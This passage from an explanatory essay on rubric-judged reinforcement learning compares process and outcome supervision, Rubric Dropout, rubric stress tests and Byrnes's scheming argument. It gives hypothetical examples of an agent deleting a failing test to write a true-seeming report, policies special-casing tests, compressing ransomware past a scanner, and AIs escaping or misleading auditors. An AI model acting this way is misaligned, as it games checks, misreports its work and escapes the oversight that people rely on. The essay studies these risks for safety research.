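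Randomly removing criteria keeps the expected direction of training roughly the same, but makes leads that depend on one criterion less reliable. Suppose two responses each lead their group by a weighted total of 0.8, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 0.2 each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.4 for the single-criterion lead and 0.2 for the four-criterion lead. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

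They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout, which removed about half the criteria, raised the average late-training score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. A 4-billion-parameter model had the largest medical gain, at three points.

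Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The training judge gave false credit on 37.2% of medical criteria, compared with 40.4% without dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than it was with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

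Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut after the other is removed. If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. A version called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together and further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

The study also bears on the reweighting method of Tyagi and colleagues, which shifts weight towards criteria that currently separate the responses. In the medical test, reweighting scored 27.0% late in training, compared with 28.2% for fixed weights. Yang and colleagues suspect that the criteria that vary most are often those the policy is learning to game. Reweighting may therefore provide more signal but also increase false credit, though each condition had only one run.

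Rubric Dropout mainly addresses false credit and fixed shortcuts, but it can't add a missing criterion. The stronger judge in this study also graded against rubrics, so its scores can't show whether dropout produces answers that people would prefer if they judged without a rubric.

### Stress tests for the rubric

Before training begins, developers can check a rubric for criteria that need improvement. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues do this with 169 questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. An honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient, and a sound rubric should reward that response.

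One task required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence describes no prevention trials and gives no such probability. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as though a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. The judge followed the rubric correctly and gave 100 out of 100 to an answer that asserted 0.0%, but only 36 to an honest answer.

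For each task, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Another model, the attacker, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. A judge scores that answer and a prepared honest one. A checker decides whether the attacker's answer makes claims that the evidence doesn't support. The rubric fails if an unsupported answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

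On 150 of the tasks, rubrics from eleven models failed 8% to 26% of the time. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, they failed 36% to 98% of the time. Rubrics that followed the researchers' own statement of what an honest answer must and must not claim never failed on those 45 tasks. This shows that a safe rubric is possible, but these rubrics had an advantage because the checker used the same statements.

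Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of evidence helped only partly. On the difficult tasks, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant by the usual standard, before correcting for the three comparisons. When Claude Opus 4.8 drafted six rubrics for each task, 27 of the 45 tasks had both safe and unsafe rubrics, so developers should test the exact rubric they plan to use.

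A developer can't fix the problem by rewarding every refusal, because that would teach the policy to avoid answerable questions. The benchmark therefore includes 48 questions that can be answered from the evidence, many of which look like the impossible ones.

The attacker reads the rubric and tries to beat it, while a policy in training receives only rewards. A policy might therefore take a long time to reach some of these failures, or never reach them. Qin and colleagues didn't test this by training a policy on the rubrics. The measured failure rates also depend heavily on the checker. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5 as the checker, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other two checkers also flagged all 15 answers that Claude Opus 5 flagged, so the rubrics for those answers are the clearest candidates for repair.

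## Placing whole training set-ups

The four checks are most useful when a developer records the answers together for a whole training set-up. The table below does this for five set-ups. The first three come from published studies, the fourth is a common way to score mathematics answers, and the last is a hypothetical agent that works for a day and is scored on its final report.

| Set-up | The judge sees | The criteria grade | Did results shape the standard? | Can persuasive text win credit? |
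|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics | The whole response | Result, method and presentation | No, the criteria come from reference answers | Yes, often with a weak judge |
| Mang and colleagues' rubrics for full mathematical solutions | The whole solution | Mostly method | A little, because known answers decided which rubrics they kept | Yes, sometimes |
| Sheng and colleagues' rubrics for the chain of thought | The chain of thought | Mostly method, with a separate reward for the answer | Yes, right answers decide which criteria count | Yes, but it can't lift a wrong answer above a right one |
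| A judge of the final answer | The answer and a known correct one | Result | Yes, the known answer is the standard | Sometimes, since empty text has fooled similar judges |
| A day-long agent | Its final report | The results and methods that the report describes | No | Yes, easily |

Each record leads to a separate classification for each meaning of "process":

| Set-up | Step feedback | Decomposed work | Foresight approval |
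|---|---|---|---|
| Medical rubrics | Outcome | In between, nearer outcome | Process, with only one step |
| Rubrics for full solutions | Outcome | In between, nearer outcome | Process, with only one step |
| Rubrics selected by right answers | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Final answer only | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Day-long agent | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |

All five are outcome supervision in the step-feedback sense because each gives one reward for a whole attempt.

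The medical rubrics count as foresight approval because the judge scores the advice before any patient acts on it. The reference answers don't change this, because they are opinions about good advice, not records of how patients fared. But each response is a single action, so there are no later rewards to exclude.

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment. Mang and colleagues' policy receives neither until it has finished its mathematical solution, so the whole solution is one step, even though it has many lines and the judge reads the last before scoring the first. If the judge read the whole solution and then gave each line its own reward, each line would be a step, and the judge would no longer be giving foresight approval.

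The rubrics selected by right answers are outcome supervision in all three senses, although they look the most like process supervision. They belong at the outcome end of Ought's spectrum because the criteria stay in use only if they predict right answers. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude process rewards that developers work out backwards from outcomes.

The judge that checks the final answer against a known one is the simplest case, because a correct answer is the outcome the developer wants. Without a known answer, the judge could only rate how plausible the answer looked. That would be foresight approval of a single step, but still outcome supervision in the other two senses.

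Suppose the day-long agent has to find out why a clinic's appointment reminders sometimes fail to go out, repair the program and write a two-page report. It takes 400 actions, such as opening files, editing code and running tests. The judge scores the report, and training applies that score to all 400 actions. A criterion such as "explains how it tested the repair" is about method, but the judge can grade only the agent's account of the testing. Any action can earn credit by making the report look better, so this is outcome supervision in every sense.

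### When the judge looks at the agent's work

Suppose an agent attempts the clinic job eight times and each time can't get one test to pass. Seven of its reports admit this and score 6 out of 10. In the eighth attempt, the agent deletes the failing test in the morning, so its report can accurately state that the program passes every test, and the report scores 9. GRPO gives the eighth attempt an advantage of +2.65, which makes every action in it more likely, including the deletion.

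Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, where getting the undeserved reward takes at least two steps. Deleting the test earns nothing without the report, and the report's claim would be false if the test were still there.

The placement changes if the judge approves each action in advance. The judge sees the work so far and the proposal to delete the test, but not what follows. Training credits its approval to that action alone. If the judge disapproves of the deletion, training discourages it, no matter how much it would have improved the report. This set-up is process supervision in the step-feedback and foresight-approval senses, and it is near the process end of Ought's spectrum, like the process-based business adviser.

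The developer still has to decide how large a step should be. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. When a reader asked about agents that operate a computer, Rohin Shah suggested also showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which would help it catch simple mistakes such as a click on the wrong link. The overseer's approval would then no longer be based purely on foresight.

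How the judge forms its opinion matters too. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce an approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the judge rates a proposed action | Consequence |
|---|---|
| It predicts whether the action would help if the judge finished the job itself | Very safe, but rules out plans the judge couldn't complete |
| It predicts whether the action will help the agent to finish | The agent can use any plan whose value the judge can see |
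| It asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a trick to succeed without identifying it as a trick |
| It finishes the job itself in a simulation and uses the score | The agent may steer the judge into completing a trick |
| It lets the agent finish the job in a simulation | Close to ordinary reinforcement learning, but tricks that the simulation can't reproduce earn nothing |
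| It lets the agent finish in reality and uses the final reward | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

A developer could describe any of these as "approving each step", but the last three use the results of finishing the job. In the clinic example, a judge that simulated the rest of the job might approve the deletion because the final report scored well.

Approval in advance may also limit what an agent can do. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an AI that is designing an aircraft and proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor would need to know the project almost as well as the AI does to pick it out from thousands of similar proposals. Byrnes suspects that an AI trained this way couldn't get anything significant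 done, though he ties this view to his own expectations about future AI.

The judge could instead read the full log of actions at the end of the day. It would probably detect the deleted test, so a misleading report would be less likely to succeed. But it would also have access to the day's results, which rules out foresight approval. If it scored each action separately, the set-up would still be process supervision in the step-feedback sense.

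The agent could also learn to produce a log that looks innocent. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money, that discovers it can send ransomware by email. A program that scans outgoing code would catch the ransomware. But if the scanner's result were part of an ordinary reward, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Foresight approval would give the agent no reason to learn to compress the code, because doing so wouldn't make the action look more useful to the overseer.

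These are the placements for the different versions:

| What the judge scores | Step feedback | Decomposed work | Foresight approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final report | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| The full log, with one score | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| The full log, with a score for each action | Process | In between | Outcome |
| Each action in advance, with credit for that action only | Process | Nearer process | Process |
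| Each action in advance, with credit for earlier actions too | Process | In between | Outcome |

The last two rows differ only in how training uses the judge's scores. In both, the judge sees the same material and may give the same scores. Shah describes giving feedback on the process and passing rewards back in time as partly independent choices, so a developer can combine them in any way.

### Does a persuadable judge turn process into outcome?

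Suppose a judge's criteria all concern method, but a policy can meet them with text that only sounds rigorous. One view is that the set-up then becomes outcome supervision, because training optimizes the policy for a single result, the judge's favourable verdict.

Byrnes made a similar objection to process-based supervision. He considered an AI that thinks privately, prints a plan, thinks again and prints the next plan. The series of plans looks like a process to someone who reads only the plans, but each plan is the *outcome* of thinking that nobody has inspected, so he found calling the system process-based "almost a shell game". If auditors reward the plans they like best, the AI's explanations may become increasingly elaborate, and eventually misleading where the auditors can't check them.

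*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an everyday example. A history teacher assigned and graded a written reflection on how pupils had done their homework. The pupils described careful work with original sources when they had used Wikipedia. The teacher meant to assess how they worked, but the reflection became one more piece of homework.

The opposite view is that what a reward is meant to measure doesn't depend on how well it measures it. A driving examiner who is too easily charmed is still assessing how people drive, not whether they reach their destination. Likewise, an outcome measure that fails is still an outcome measure. In the programming experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, the policy sometimes gamed the tests by writing code that recognized each one and returned the expected answer, but this didn't turn the tests into process supervision.

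This is a strong reply, because every form of reinforcement learning optimizes for its reward. If that were enough for a reward to count as outcome supervision, every reward would count, and the term wouldn't distinguish between them. A judge that gives higher scores for flattery also isn't measuring the outcome people want, because an answer that praises itself can still recommend the wrong dose.

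However, a criterion's wording isn't enough to determine what a reward supervises. If the judge's verdicts no longer depend on the quality of the working, training gives no feedback on method, even when the criterion is worded to assess it. Most of the new credit given by Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge was eventually false, so the policy received much less real feedback than the rubrics' wording suggests.

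An intermediate view is that the effect of persuasion depends on whether later success feeds back into the reward for earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing action $a_i$ has an incentive to control

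$$s_i, \dots, s_T \quad \text{and} \quad r_i, \dots, r_T$$

which are the present and all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only

$$s_i, \quad r_i^I \quad \text{and} \quad r_i^A$$

which are the present situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The approval is on this list, so the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current action. But it has no reason to prepare now for misleading the overseer later.

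The programming experiment fits the theorem. Both policies received the same feedback from the judge, but only the ordinary policy learned to write trivial tests.

The five set-ups show how the three views differ:

| Set-up | Only the verdict matters | Only the target matters | Feedback from later success matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical rubrics | Outcome | Mixed | Unchanged by persuasion, because there is one step |
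| Rubrics for full solutions | Outcome | Mostly process | Unchanged by persuasion, because there is one step |
| Rubrics selected by right answers | Outcome | Process, plus a reward for the answer | Outcome, because right answers select the criteria |
| Final answer only | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Day-long agent | Outcome | Mixed, if the rubric asks about method | Outcome, because the report's score reaches every action |

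The first view gives the same answer every time. It would also give that answer for an agent whose actions a judge approves in advance, whether or not earlier actions receive credit, even though that difference in credit determined whether the policy cheated in the experiments.

Classifying by target alone works well for the two set-ups where the rubric applies to a finished response. But it would count the day-long agent's reward as partly process supervision because the rubric covers how the agent tested its repair, even if the agent had deleted tests that morning.

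The intermediate view classifies the agent correctly and is the best of the three views for deciding whether persuasion changes a classification. But it doesn't reveal that a policy can earn plenty of false credit within a single response under the medical rubrics. A record should therefore include both the classification and how often the judge gives false credit. An unreliable judge of method provides poor process supervision, but it becomes part of outcome supervision when the policy can also earn credit for setting up a later success.

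The intermediate view also depends on the size of a step. In the version of process-based supervision that Byrnes discusses, an AI could think privately for five hours and then propose a single email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world while thinking. An auditor who approved the email in advance would be giving foresight approval, but would know nothing about the five hours of thinking. Byrnes accepts that this avoids rewarding the AI for seeking power in the real world. He also thinks misleading an auditor about one proposal is much less dangerous than manipulating people into helping the AI escape.

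### When to expect gaming or scheming

Classifying a training set-up as process or outcome supervision is most useful for predicting how a model might game its reward. Developers should expect combinations of actions that exploit what the judge misses when one reward covers many actions, and tricks such as padding or vague hints at missing content when it covers a single response. Farquhar and colleagues note that training a chatbot on ratings of individual responses already avoids multi-step reward hacking.

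Foresight approval removes the reward for multi-step tricks, but Farquhar and colleagues say it offers no guarantee. A series of actions that each look best to the overseer could still add up to a harmful plan. A model might also have goals that differ from its reward and take an action that commits its future self to pursuing them.

This second possibility is closer to scheming. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In *specification gaming*, the reward favours behaviour the developer didn't want. In *goal misgeneralization*, the model learns to value something that agreed with the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. His example is people who avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find rewarding, because they have learned to value other things. The placement of a reward bears directly on specification gaming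 but is much weaker evidence about what a model will come to value.

Byrnes nevertheless argues that almost every reward now in use would eventually lead to scheming. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he uses "behaviorist" for any reward that depends only on a system's visible behaviour or on the state of the world. His argument has three main steps:

1. No such reward can catch every violation of the rules, so the system sometimes earns reward for breaking them unnoticed.
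2. Training therefore supports "follow the rules" inconsistently, but supports "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" consistently. The system comes to favour the second.
3. This preference generalizes. A system that likes breaking small rules unnoticed would also like to copy itself onto the internet and gather power, if it were sure that nobody would catch it.

He thinks catching and punishing more violations doesn't solve the problem, because it teaches the system which violations people notice. He compares the system to a prisoner punished after several failed escapes, who would still leave if the guards disappeared and the gate stood open.

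Byrnes also gives a more direct reason to expect this behaviour. A powerful copy outside the laboratory could help a system score higher on almost any measure, whether the task is winning video games or writing a scientific paper. He admits that this argument isn't airtight, since training doesn't always find every effective strategy.

Judge-based rewards clearly fit his category. He includes reward models that read a language model's text and return a number, and an LLM judge with a rubric works the same way. All five set-ups in this section are therefore behaviorist, as are the versions of the agent in which a judge approves actions in advance or reads the log.

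A judge that reads the chain of thought is a less obvious case, because the text is supposed to show how the model thinks. But the model also writes that text, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that a smarter model might treat it as more behaviour to optimize. Byrnes is interested in alternatives that interpret the system's internal workings. His argument still applies after a switch from outcome to process supervision, in any of the three senses, if the judge still sees only text and actions.

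He thinks foresight approval limits the danger, but he rejects it mainly because he expects it to make AI much less capable. His secondary worry is that training on short-term approval could still produce long-term desires by accident.

Byrnes's argument is mostly about "brain-like AGI", a type of AI that nobody has built yet. It would invent technologies and carry out complex projects using learning methods similar to the human brain's. He thinks the argument would also apply to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, but he didn't think this was true of the models of 2025. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls aligning such future systems much harder than aligning today's language models. His claim is about what a system would *want* to do, not whether it would ever get a safe opportunity to do it.

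Shah replied that training rewards actions only over a limited period, so a secret attempt to gain power earns reward only if it produces results within that period. The period was short at the time. He thought the argument supported saying "this might happen" but not predicting doom. Byrnes answered that brain-like AI wouldn't have this limit, because people can plan much further ahead than anything they have been rewarded for. He gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who was pursuing a 30-year career plan. Another commenter expected the period to grow to a year or even ten years, because many valuable tasks depend on long memory.

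They also disagreed about using AI assistants to oversee training. Shah argued that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the system can't exploit them systematically. He thought Byrnes was assuming that adversaries would be flawless but assistants wouldn't. Byrnes conceded that assistants might keep a system from getting far towards scheming, and revised his post. But he maintained that occasional undetected violations would still teach it to enjoy getting away with things, and that this could generalize, as when a child who enjoys climbing trees wants to go to space.

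A third objection was that the argument also applies to any imperfect reward based on a system's internal workings, since the system might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, accepting that his argument applies to some rewards that aren't behaviorist, such as rewards for curiosity.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that models like DeepSeek-R1 show few signs of scheming because they learn much of their reasoning from human text, and reinforcement learning changes it relatively little. It also argues that most of the training teaches them better ways to solve problems, and that they would struggle to guess how a judge will score them. The post puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AI systems that can make safety research ten times faster, whereas its author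 might have guessed 25% in 2022.

A researcher who had studied an experimental OpenAI model disputed part of this, because that model reasoned at length about what its reward might be, and did so more as training continued. The post's author replied that these examples came from tests that pointed the model towards such behaviour, and limited the original claim to ordinary training. The researcher thought that models weren't yet scheming because developers didn't often train them on long tasks, so they hadn't formed lasting hidden goals.

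The author worried most about training that rewards "robust sycophancy", where a model has to guess what its developers hope to find, then produce evidence that supports this and withstands their questions. A day-long agent scored on its own report could easily face this pressure, especially if it controls most of the evidence a judge would use to check its claims. Its task is also long, which the researcher considered important. Of the five set-ups, it therefore gives the most reason to worry about scheming, even if every criterion in its rubric is about method.
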